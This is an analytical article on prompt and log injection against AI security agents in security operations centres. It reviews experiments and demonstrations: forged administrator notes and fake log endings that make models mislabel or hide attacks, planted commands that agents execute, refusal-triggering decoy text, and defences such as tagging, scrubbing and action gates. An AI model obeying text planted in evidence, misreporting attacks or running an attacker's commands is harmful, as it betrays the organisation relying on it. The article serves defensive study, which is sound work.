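# Hardening AI security agents against attack: containment, integrity checks and segmented access

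## What AI security agents do and how attackers reach them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's networks and respond to intrusions. It works mostly from logs, which are records of activity on servers, laptops, firewalls and cloud services. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the logs, parses them into fields and raises an alert when something in them matches a rule. On each machine, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software reports activity and can disconnect the machine from the network. These systems raise more alerts than most teams can read, and vendors now sell AI security agents to work through them. These agents are language models that read security data and can call tools, meaning functions in other software, to investigate or respond.

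Google's triage agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June 2026, according to Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*. They also claim that the agent does in 60 seconds what typically takes an analyst 30 minutes. Both work for Google, so these are the company's own figures. Microsoft followed in November with the general release of agents that triage alerts, investigate attacks and write detection rules, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*.

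Attackers write much of what these agents read. The agents have to examine intruders' web requests, login attempts and malware, and a model that takes instructions in plain language can treat a sentence in that evidence as an instruction.

### Scripts, playbooks and agents

Older automation either does not have this problem or has it in a form that programmers know how to fix. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* traces the development from scripts to playbooks to agents. A script is a short fixed program, such as one that blocks an address after ten failed logins. A playbook is a longer chain of set steps across several products, and it fails when an attack unfolds in a way its author did not foresee. Both handle a username only as a string to compare or copy. An agent chooses its next step based on what it reads, so it can respond to an attack that no playbook covers, but text written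 by an attacker can also influence that choice. Vendors tend to combine agents with playbooks. Ramsey and Chakravarty describe agents that gather evidence and reason about it while fixed playbooks carry out the response and analysts control high-impact actions.

Some agents only advise and others act. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* distinguishes assisted use, where the model chats or summarises, from agents that complete a workflow. The distinction is less clear in real products. The triage agent that Microsoft documents starts automatically when a relevant alert appears and decides whether the threat is real. It leaves real threats open for an analyst and resolves the others as false alarms. Nearly all its permissions are read permissions, and it cannot isolate a machine. But it can also manage alerts, and closing an alert may be its most useful action for an intruder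 who wants to stay unnoticed.

The agents with the most access, like those *LogJack* (2026) tests, read cloud logs to diagnose faults and can run commands on the infrastructure. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) instead studied a model with no tools. They argue that even such a model can delay containment or mislead the analyst who relies on it by producing a wrong label or summary.

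### One failed login, from log entry to response

Suppose an attacker with no account tries to log in to a public server over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. The attacker enters a sentence addressed to an AI as the username. The login fails, as the attacker expected, and the server writes a log line with the time, its own name, the source address and the username exactly as typed.

For LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a consultant at the security company tried the same thing with Windows. The documentation had led him to expect a limit of 20 characters, but when he put 120 characters in the username and another 120 in the domain name, the failed-login event kept all 240. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, Microsoft judged that this did not need an immediate fix. That is understandable, since a log is supposed to record what somebody typed.

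The line now crosses two trust boundaries, places where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) treats the raw logs as untrusted, the SIEM as semi-trusted and the model as trusted but vulnerable. At the first boundary, the SIEM takes in the line and splits it into fields. The system still has the username's provenance at this point, a record of where it came from and who could have written it. A rule then fires, perhaps because this is the fifth failure in a minute, and the SIEM raises an alert containing the username.

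At the second boundary, a program pastes the alert into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers. In Gazani and colleagues' prototype, the program puts the full log line, related earlier output and the source address into a template that includes an instruction to act as a SOC analyst. The model must answer with its reasoning and one of four actions: block an address, delete a file, kill a process or do nothing. Gazani and colleagues call this boundary the most critical. The model receives the attacker's sentence and the SOC's own instructions as one run of text unless the designers preserve the record of where each came from.

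The planted text can then change the model's conclusion. In LevelBlue's Windows test, the text told the model to change the workstation name and source address in its summary and not to mention the change. The model complied. Its summary named an unrelated payroll workstation and advised the analyst to review the false address for malicious activity. If the model only advises, an analyst may waste time investigating the wrong machine. If the model can act on its own, it may cut off the payroll workstation.

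### Why the model cannot keep the two apart

In this attack, called prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. It is called log injection when the text is in log fields whose content the attacker chooses. Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks this comparison is dangerous. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a developer can use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the engine will never run data as a command. A language model only uses its text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the developer has no separate channel for data.

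Developers try to supply the missing boundary with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the system's owner, the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how these tags affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier on the activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect. They then applied it to text written in the style of a user but wrapped in the tag for tool output. In four models, the style overrode the tag, and the classifier still gave a probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text came from the user.

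This also affects behaviour. Ye and colleagues hid commands in web pages in 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file. The attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the classifier rated the command least user-like, and 70 per cent of the time when it rated the command most user-like. Stating that the following text came from the user was often enough to raise the rating. The four models tested had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

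Models do resist some attacks. Ye and colleagues attribute this to memory of familiar attack wordings rather than an understanding of where text comes from. The log experiments are consistent with that explanation. The older, small model that Pandey and Bhujang tested never labelled an attack benign because of a stock order to disregard its instructions, but it often did so because of a forged note from an administrator. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as worth having, but not as a hard security boundary.

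### Points of entry

Logs are the easiest way for attackers to reach an agent. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who has no credentials or inside access and only sends traffic to a public service. The log records the attacker's text verbatim in web addresses, browser identification strings, DNS queries (requests to look up a site's name) and attempted usernames. Blocking the traffic does not close this route. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports a demonstration by the startup Tenet in which a firewall blocked a malicious request but logged it word for word. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent followed the text in the log and pointed the organisation's DNS settings at the attacker's domain.

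Security agents take in malware samples and source code because their job is to examine them. Slides from a 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference reproduce an instruction, found in a malware sample, for an AI analyst to report no malware. The slides also mention reported success with PowerShell script comments containing a request for a summary that leaves out the malicious activity. Comments have no effect when a script runs, so they can only influence a person or program that reads the code.

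Threat feeds are lists of suspicious addresses and files that organisations share. Gazani and colleagues point out that an attacker can submit an entry to a public feed and put instructions in its description. The text then stays in a third party's database until an ordinary event causes the SIEM to look up the entry.

Stored memory, model files and tool descriptions are a different kind of target, because the owner means them to steer the agent. Microsoft's triage agent can store lessons from analysts' feedback on email alerts and apply them to similar alerts later. An analyst has to approve each lesson, which is sensible because a false one would keep producing wrong verdicts long after the original email had gone. Gazani and colleagues list memory poisoning among the risks their own design leaves open. Someone who can alter the model file can change the agent's behaviour on every alert,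 or only on alerts that contain a chosen trigger. The model picks a tool by reading the supplier's description of it, so the supplier, or anyone who breaks into the supplier's server, writes part of the prompt. The server can also be a weak point in other ways. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes vulnerable software, downloaded more than 100,000 times, that connects agents to a common type of database.

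### Four things an attacker may want

Seymour's conference poster *Poisoning the SOC* lists four results an attacker can seek through log fields: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis and attacker-directed tool calls. It is a good classification, though it gives no success rates. An attacker can use the failed login to pursue all four.

An attacker might suppress a finding by writing in the username that an administrator has already cleared the event. Pandey and Bhujang found that in summaries the model usually left the attack out or softened it rather than labeling it benign, so a monitor that searched only for explicit benign verdicts would have missed nearly all of the successful injections.

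An attacker can create a false trail as LevelBlue did with the payroll workstation. The attack does more harm if the agent can respond to threats, because the agent can then do the damage itself while faithfully following its instructions. Addington's test suite includes five such cases, in which spoofed logs implicate the organisation's internal machines.

The attacker can stop the analysis by padding the username with so many characters that the alert overflows the model's context, or by including text that makes the model refuse the task. If an input filter discards every alert that contains a suspected injection, the attacker can also suppress an alert by putting an injection in it. Gazani and colleagues avoid this by writing a high-priority record for the analysts whenever their guardrails block something.

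To direct the agent's tools, the attacker exploits what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its legitimate privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, an attacker at a login prompt who cannot change a firewall rule may be able to get the agent that reads the username to change it. Trend Micro stresses that such an attack is hard to notice because the agent uses its permitted tools within the privileges its owner gave it, which sets off no alarm. In an ordinary program, the developer can prevent this by checking whose authority lies behind each request. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that developers can only limit the likelihood of such attacks and the harm they cause.

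An exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista offers a simple rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is workable for an assistant that sorts email. But a security agent that followed the rule strictly would lose all its privileges when it read an anonymous attacker's failed login, and could not respond. The security operations center (SOC) therefore has to find a way to let text from attackers inform a privileged action without letting it determine which action the agent takes.

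### Which remedy bears on which aim

| Remedy | Aims it bears on | In the failed-login case |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter: a rule or classifier that inspects material before the model reads it | All four, by lowering the odds; it can itself stop the analysis if it discards alerts | Flags or shortens the username |
| Integrity check: a comparison of the model, its instructions or its memory with a known good copy | All four, if the attacker altered one of these | Finds nothing wrong |
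| Sandbox: an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach | Directed tools; also stopped analysis, when a hostile file would crash the machine that examines it | Matters only if the agent runs commands |
| Divided access: separate agents and credentials for separate tasks | Directed tools; also suppression, if the agent that reads the log cannot close the alert | The agent that reads the username cannot block or isolate anything |
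| Action gate: code outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates each proposed action | Directed tools; harmful responses to a false trail; suppression, if closing an alert counts as an action | Escalates a proposal to isolate the payroll workstation |

Integrity checks detect alteration, so they help against a changed model file or a planted memory but not against hostile text in genuine evidence. In the failed-login case, they find nothing wrong because the model is the one the owner installed and the log accurately records what the attacker typed.

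Sandboxes, divided access and action gates restrict what an agent can do, so they help little when an agent only writes summaries and the harm comes from an analyst trusting a false one. Narrow permissions don't fully protect agents that act, either. Microsoft's newest controls give an agent only the authority its approved task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) notes that an agent with exactly the right access can still encounter a malicious instruction in an outside document.

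### What the evidence can establish

Claims about these attacks and remedies are based on experiments, demonstrations, field cases and proofs, all of which are easy to overinterpret.

A controlled experiment can measure how often an attack works and what changes the rate. Pandey and Bhujang tested 120 malicious log entries with each combination of attack, task and defence, enough to estimate most rates to within 7 to 9 percentage points. Their use of one model and synthetic logs made the experiment less realistic. Their results also give a good reason to test a real model. A simulated analyst that they calibrated on earlier studies predicted that the stock order to disregard instructions would suppress 92 per cent of malicious entries in the classification task, but it suppressed none when they tested the real model.

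One successful demonstration is enough to show that an attack path exists through a product people use. It gives little idea of how often the attack would work elsewhere, because the demonstrators choose the configuration and the wording. Tenet says its firewall-log attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but that figure comes from the company's own laboratory test.

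Field cases come from actual attacks and failures, so they are the best evidence of what attackers try. They are poor evidence of how often these incidents happen, because victims may not notice them and don't have to report them. They can also prove less than they seem to. For example, a malware sample that contains a message for an AI analyst proves that its author tried to influence one, but not that any AI tool followed the message.

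A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Addington proves that an action gate called Agent-Lock will never let an agent disrupt a Tier-0 asset, a system such as a domain controller whose loss disables identity or central control across the organisation. The gate blocks any action on a list of disruptive actions if its target is on the register of Tier-0 assets. Addington assumes that the register is correct, that the attacker cannot change it or the gate's code, that the tools do only what the gate was designed to account for, and that the attacker has manipulated at most one log record per decision. The last assumption seems unnecessary, since the gate's rule does not use the logs. The proof does depend on the others. For example, a domain controller with the wrong label in the register would lose its protection. Closing an alert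 is not on the list of disruptive actions, so the proof does not cover an attacker who only wants a failed login ignored.

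## Controlled experiments: wrong conclusions, harmful commands and refusals

An attacker who wants a failed login ignored has to make the model draw the wrong conclusion from it. Pandey and Bhujang measured how often this works. They generated logs of six kinds of attack, such as SQL injection and credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords in bulk), and mixed them with logs of ordinary traffic. They planted text in every malicious log, in a randomly chosen field that an outsider can fill in. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then read each log and either labelled the event, summarised it or recommended a response.

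Some of the planted texts contained an order for the model to disregard its instructions, and some were written as if by a person in authority, such as a SOC administrator. Others imitated the structure around the log, with a fake end to the log followed by a final verdict. The rest contained an order disguised as encoded data. Combining the four kinds of text with three tasks and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious and 80 harmless logs.

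### False authority and forged endings

With no defence in place, the false claims of authority led the model to label 82 of the 120 malicious logs (68 per cent) benign. Pandey and Bhujang think the claims changed how much weight the model gave to the evidence, rather than causing it to overlook the attacks. This is plausible, because a genuine administrator's note is a good reason to close an alert. However, administrators don't leave notes in the username of a failed login. The prompt included the name of each field, so the model had the information it needed to see this, but it usually accepted the claim anyway.

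All 48 conditions included planted text, so the experiment did not measure how often the model would have misjudged an untouched log. The fake encoding is almost as good a control, because it added text to the same kinds of log and never produced the attacker's intended result under any task or defence. So the model could recognise these attacks, and extra text alone did not confuse it.

Forged endings worked best against summaries, where they succeeded 96 per cent of the time with no defence. In one case the log contained an obvious SQL injection, but the summary described routine application traffic. To write a summary, the model has to decide which facts matter, what to leave out and how to express doubt, whereas a label requires only one decision. Pandey and Bhujang argue that these extra decisions give the attacker more to work with.

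Differences in scoring alone do not appear to explain the gap. A label counted as a success for the attacker only if it was "benign", whereas a summary counted if it left out the attack, played it down or accepted the planted verdict. But Pandey and Bhujang also recorded how often the model downgraded an attack without labelling it benign, and this happened in fewer than 8 per cent of cases in every labelling condition. The same forged endings produced benign labels for 17 per cent of undefended logs, so counting downgrades as successes would have raised that to 25 per cent at most.

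### What the four levels of defence changed

The undefended prompt simply listed each field's name and value. The first real defence put tags around every field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two kept the tags and each added something: either a scrubber that replaced suspicious keywords before the model saw them, or a program that forced the answer into one of a few fixed forms. These are the success rates for the two kinds of text that worked:

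| Task and planted text | No defence | Tagged fields | Tags and scrubber | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, forged ending | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged ending | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, forged ending | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

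In the labelling task, tags helped most against false authority. They helped much less against forged endings, which makes sense because text written to look as if it comes after the log also looks as if it is outside the tags. The scrubber worked better against forged endings, probably because they contain recognisable words and symbols.

Oddly, fixed answers made labelling worse than tags alone. False authority succeeded 33 per cent of the time with fixed answers and 15 per cent with tags alone, a difference too large to put down to chance with 120 logs in each condition. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a choice between two labels makes the model more likely to answer "benign". But they also describe this defence as allowing three labels (benign, suspicious and malicious), so the explanation is doubtful. Perhaps the program that converts the model's answer into a label is partly responsible.

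Across all attacks, the average success rate was 26.6 per cent with no defence and 11.8 per cent with fixed answers, the best of the four. That average makes the defences look better than they are, because half of the attacks almost never worked, even with no defence. For false authority and forged endings alone, the rates were about 51 per cent with no defence, 33 with tags, 23 with the scrubber and 24 with fixed answers. The scrubber and fixed answers are therefore about equally good, but an attacker who chooses these two attacks still succeeds nearly one time in four against either defence. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the two defences together.

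Success rates are lower for recommended responses than for summaries, but each success with a recommended response means the model advised no action on a real attack.

The weakness isn't limited to GPT-4o-mini. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 83.4 per cent across three production models under baseline conditions.

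An attacker can also mislead a model without planting an instruction. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, asked Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model from Anthropic, to reconstruct readable code from deliberately scrambled JavaScript. The variables had misleading names, such as "attraction" for a force that repels. The model kept the wrong names in all 12 runs of one test, including three in which the prompt warned that the names might be adversarial and asked the model to check them. In 15 of 17 runs that he scored by hand, the model described the operation correctly in a comment but kept the wrong name in the code. When he asked it to write a fresh implementation instead, the wrong names mostly disappeared.

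This study is small. It covers two harmless programs, and its only author knew which names were wrong when he did the scoring. Still, the failure it describes involved no planted instructions, so a search for them would miss it. Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence*, a conference poster from Microsoft, describes a similar problem with alerts. She altered one piece of evidence at a time and found that a single field could change a triage agent's verdict while its reasoning stayed coherent. She gives no rates, but if she is right, an analyst can't catch these errors by checking whether the explanation sounds sensible.

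### Commands copied from logs

The most harm GPT-4o-mini could do in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment was to give bad advice. Harsh Shah, an independent researcher, built *LogJack* to test agents that can act on what they read. He told eight models that they were cloud debugging assistants and gave them three tools for reading records and two for running commands. His test program intercepted the commands, so none of them did any damage. Thirty-two of the records contained a planted command, often disguised as the documented fix for a fault. If run, these commands would have granted privileges, copied data to the attacker, changed settings or run the attacker's code. Ten more records described realistic faults with nothing planted in them.

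Each model received each record five times, for 160 trials with planted commands and 50 without. The first three columns of figures below come from a prompt that allowed the assistant to investigate and fix problems. For the last column, Shah added an instruction to report findings and not fix anything.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on a harmless record | Ran the planted command when told not to fix anything |
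|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 31 of 160 trials. Shah describes these as investigation and repair commands that the model came up with itself. The planted text probably provoked them, because Sonnet ran no dangerous commands in 50 trials on the harmless records.

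The same comparison has a different result for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless records (18 per cent) than on attacked ones (15.6 per cent). Planted text did steer it in the 14 trials where it copied the command, but its overall rate of dangerous commands is not evidence that the attacks had an effect, because it ran such commands about as often without them. Llama 3.3 ran dangerous commands on harmless records far more often. Some of the harmless records described incidents that had already been resolved. Shah included these to test whether models would repeat the old repairs, which would make an agent dangerous even without an attacker.

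Shah's definition of "dangerous" is rough. He counted a command as dangerous if it matched a list of text patterns, and he did not check the list against human judgement. A change to access permissions counts as dangerous even if it is the right repair.

The word-for-word rates also somewhat understate how often planted text steers a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the address that would have received stolen data and ran the rest, which changed a production setting. The attacker got part of what they wanted, but the command no longer matched the planted text. The program also stopped each trial at the first dangerous command, so in Sonnet's 31 trials the model might have run the planted command next.

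*LogJack* also counts how often the models detected the planted text. Sonnet did so in 115 trials and Opus in 128, and Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are distinct abilities. The Gemini case supports him, but these totals don't. Sonnet ran 31 dangerous commands and Opus 25, so each model's detections and dangerous commands add up to fewer than its 160 trials. It's possible that neither model ever detected an attack and then ran a dangerous command, and we would need the number of trials with both to find out.

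Disguising the text made a large difference. In all five trials of each text, GPT-4o resisted one that was openly presented as a system override and followed another that cited an operating procedure. Devstral's stated justification for one of its commands was that the logs documented the fix. This resembles the false authority in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, although here it came from a made-up procedure number rather than an administrator.

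### The read-only instruction and the cloud providers' filters

Adding one sentence against carrying out fixes brought seven of the eight models to below 2 per cent and stopped all the dangerous commands on harmless records. This is an impressive result for one sentence, but the agent then no longer fixes anything, and a SOC that only wants findings can get the same result more reliably by removing the tools that run commands. Llama, which still had those tools, ignored the sentence in nearly a third of trials, and in seven of 30 trials it tried to run the attacker's code from outside.

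A third version of the prompt told the models to carry out fixes directly. Oddly, Llama's attempts to run outside code fell from 29 of 30 trials to 19, while GPT-4o's rose from 22 to 28. The two Claude models made no such attempts under any of the prompts. Predicting how a particular model will respond from the wording of a prompt seems unwise.

Shah also passed every record through filters that cloud providers sell for catching prompt injection. The filters only logged their findings, so the models still received every record. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attacks, the most blatant, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI flagged one attack and one harmless record. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect what tools return, so it couldn't catch an attack that arrived this way.

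The filters did detect the same planted texts when Shah removed the log around them. He thinks timestamps, service names and error messages make an attack look like normal operations to a classifier trained on cruder examples. If so, a SOC might do better to scan each attacker-controlled field separately before assembling the prompt. He didn't test this, and it wouldn't help when the field itself contains a plausible error report. When he reported the failure to Google, the company replied that its vulnerability reward programme doesn't cover ways around its AI guardrails.

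Checks on the proposed commands worked somewhat better because dangerous commands have recognisable forms, but Shah gives no rates for these checks. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) applies such checks to automated responses, so even a successful injection can trigger only the actions a policy allows.

### Text that makes an agent stop

Planted text can also make an agent refuse to continue. The best measurements come from Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, such as fake credentials, that raise an alert when an intruder reads them. The decoy tested in its *Context Bombs* (2026) contained a short text on a subject that AI developers train their models to avoid. Tracebit wanted to stop attackers' agents, whereas in a SOC an attacker would plant the text to stop the defenders' agent.

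The researchers built an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and deliberately misconfigured it to open ten routes of attack. They gave an agent the keys to an account with few privileges and told it to act as a red teamer, a tester who plays the attacker, and to do as much as it could without destroying anything. They tested five models. In some runs the cloud account had no decoys, and in the others it had one decoy secret containing the planted text.

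Over 152 runs, the planted text cut the share in which the agent became full administrator from 57 per cent to 5, and the share in which it completed any route of attack from 91 per cent to 15. Claude Opus 4.8 was the strongest attacker, gaining administrator access in 93 per cent of runs without the text, but in none with it. Kimi K2.6 was harder to stop, completing a route in 80 per cent of runs without the text and 22 per cent with it.

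These effects are so large that chance can't explain them, but the design leaves some doubt about the cause. The researchers had no runs with a plain decoy, so we can't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy. This may matter a little. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), Tracebit's announcement of the study, reports that agents in an earlier experiment were much less likely to reach the worst outcomes when warned that they might face deception, and an agent that spots a decoy might likewise become more careful. The researchers also dropped runs that they judged to have failed for unrelated reasons, such as an unavailable model, which is a delicate judgement in a study of agents that stop working. The 152 runs covered five models and two conditions, or about 15 runs per model in each condition, and zero successes in 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 22 per cent. Tracebit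 now sells the technique as a feature of its decoys, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the experiment.

### Whether defenders' agents would stop too

The mechanism doesn't require the agent to be an attacker, because the subject of the text is what triggers a guardrail in the model or in the service that runs it. Tracebit's researchers mostly avoided texts about hacking, reasoning that an agent already breaking into an account had shown it would tolerate them. They also screened candidate texts on agents doing routine maintenance in a small simulated account and kept the most effective ones. This screening is the part of the study closest to a defender's situation, but the researchers don't publish the rates from it.

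They concede that the texts might stop an organisation's own agents. They answer that a maintenance agent usually reads one particular secret, whereas an intruder lists them all and so is much more likely to find the text. This is a reasonable answer for maintenance agents, but it doesn't work when an attacker has put the text in suspicious material that a triage agent has to open.

Tracebit found that texts which caused a refusal on their own mostly failed once an agent had accumulated tens of thousands of tokens of other material, and it took many attempts to find ones that still worked. An agent triaging a single alert may read far less than that, so I suspect a SOC's agent is easier to stop this way than an attacker's.

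Guzmán Lorenzo's tests are some evidence against this. When comments in harmless code contained legal threats or references to weapons of mass destruction, Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed them as dead code or prompt injection and carried on in all seven tests. It did refuse in all three runs where readable code contained functions that worked like malware, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use a model to analyse malware. When the malware was thoroughly scrambled, the model analysed it in full.

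He also found that presenting a harmless file as a security task produced refusals in all five runs. This figure may be too high because he counted refusals by searching for words such as "malware" and "compromised", which a cooperative security analysis would also contain, and he checked only ten runs by hand.

Researchers have aimed the same trick at ordinary users. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) describes planted documents that link the subject of a question to physical harm, prejudice or legal risk, so that an assistant that retrieves them refuses to answer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran into refusals during a real incident. Defenders therefore seem likely to face the same kind of refusal, but we can't tell how often from Tracebit's percentages.

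Attackers can also stall an agent without making it refuse. Some organisations use a second model as a guard to inspect what the agent reads or does. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that planted text in the style of the guard's analysis made such models reason in loops and use 13 to 63 times as many tokens. In complete systems, the delay grew by a factor of up to 148. If the system allows actions when the guard runs out of time, the attacker also gets past the guard.

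A refusal at least leaves a trace, so a SOC can send the refused alert to a person or a different model and treat the refusal itself as suspicious. The Chinese models in Tracebit's study stopped mainly at politically sensitive text when Chinese providers ran them, so a SOC might avoid some of these refusals by running such a model on its own machines. Attackers can also run these models themselves. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* points out that triggering refusals works only against agents with guardrails, and predicts that more attackers will use models without them.

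### What a low success rate is worth

Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied none of the planted commands in 160 trials, but its true copying rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no copied commands in 160 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^160. At a true rate of 1 per cent, about one such experiment in five would produce no copied commands. *LogJack* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval whose upper end is about 2.3 per cent, the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5 per cent.

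Rates this low still matter because an attacker can try again and loses almost nothing when a login fails. At 1 per cent per attempt, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the attacker has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Reaching that chance takes roughly 3/*p* attempts, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. An attacker would need about 130 attempts at 2.3 per cent, but only about 24 at the 11.8 per cent that Pandey and Bhujang measured for their best defence.

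All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, and they probably aren't. Shah's 160 trials were 32 texts with five tries each, and GPT-4o behaved the same way all five times on each of the two texts above. If Sonnet is that consistent, the repeats add almost no information and the result is effectively zero successes in 32, which raises the upper bound from 2.3 to 11 per cent.

The attacker's best strategy also depends on how consistently each text works. A success rate of 1 per cent could mean that every text works one time in a hundred, or that one text in a hundred works nearly every time. In the second case, sending a failed text 300 times is useless, and the attacker should vary the wording. Once they find a text that works, they can reuse it against every organisation with the same model and a similar prompt.

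How much a single success matters also depends on the attacker's aim. If the attacker wants the agent to run a command, one success in 300 attempts may be all they need. If they want an intrusion to go unnoticed, one success hides only one alert, and the other 299 attempts may have raised more. Suppose an intrusion sets off five alerts and the attacker has a 68 per cent chance of suppressing each. If these chances are independent, the chance of suppressing all five is only about 15 per cent, though it would be higher if a text that fools the model once tends to fool it every time. Repeated attempts are therefore a greater concern for agents that can act than for a SOC's agents that only sort alerts.

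### Synthetic logs, hand-written attacks and old models

Pandey and Bhujang used a program to generate their logs from templates, and the model read each log separately. Real logs go through parsers that shorten and rewrite fields, which may destroy a planted text or leave it intact. In LevelBlue's Windows test, the 240 planted characters remained intact. Seymour examined which fields reach a production SIEM and can then steer an agent, but without figures from him we don't know how much of the 68 or 96 per cent would remain in a working SOC.

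The number of surrounding logs also affects whether an attack succeeds. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, a search program picked out relevant logs and five small open models summarised them, across 2,250 runs. With ten logs in the collection, a single planted text succeeded in 60.4 per cent of runs. With 50 logs, it still reached the models every time but never succeeded, perhaps because the other logs diluted it. With 100 logs, it never succeeded because the search program never retrieved it, so that result doesn't show that the models resisted it. A SOC can't count on log volume for protection, since analysts narrow their searches to a few suspicious events, and the attacker's are likely to be among them.

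People wrote the planted texts in both log experiments by hand, and a determined attacker could do better. Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026), in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, used a genetic algorithm, which generates many variants of a text, keeps the most successful and recombines them. The resulting texts misled agents that analyse compiled programs. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) describes their follow-up, in which attacks that adapted to a classifier evaded it in 13 of 20 cases. An outsider usually can't see how a SOC's agent responds, which makes it harder to refine attacks this way, but they can often rent the same model and test attacks on that.

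According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet's firewall-log attack had its 90 per cent success rate against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model that copied nothing in Shah's test. The two tests used different texts, tools and prompts, so their results don't contradict each other. However, they do show that Shah's zero applies to his 32 texts and his test program, not to the model in general.

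Shah also tested each agent alone, but many products now use several agents that pass work to one another. *When Binaries Talk Back* cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which planted text got GPT-4o to execute code 2 to 4 per cent of the time in single-agent systems and 72 to 80 per cent of the time in a multi-agent system. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the way agents delegate tasks and pass on only part of the context.

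Success rates also go out of date quickly. The rates predicted from the earlier studies behind Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst correlated poorly with the real model's, at only 0.22 for labels and 0.47 for recommended responses. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are already old, and Tracebit was testing Opus 4.8 three months after Shah tested Opus 4.6. Newer models may well resist planted commands better, but they could also refuse more often, because developers add guardrails as their models become more capable. Tracebit could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because its guardrails blocked the simulated attack from the start.

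## Demonstrations against security tools in use

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber got known malware past Cylance's antivirus product, which relied on a machine-learning model, by adding strings from a video game to the malicious files. The strings did not change what the malware did. Well before vendors built security tools on language models, the bypass showed that irrelevant content could sway a learned detector.

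Cylance's detector could only misclassify a file, but an agent that makes the same mistake may then run it.

### Friendly Fire: a code review that runs the attacker's program

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated an attack called Friendly Fire in the AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026). They attacked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose makers also promote them for finding security flaws. They tested four recent versions of Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 as the model, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Claude Code ran in "auto-mode" and Codex in "auto-review", where a classifier decides whether to allow commands that would otherwise wait for the user's approval.

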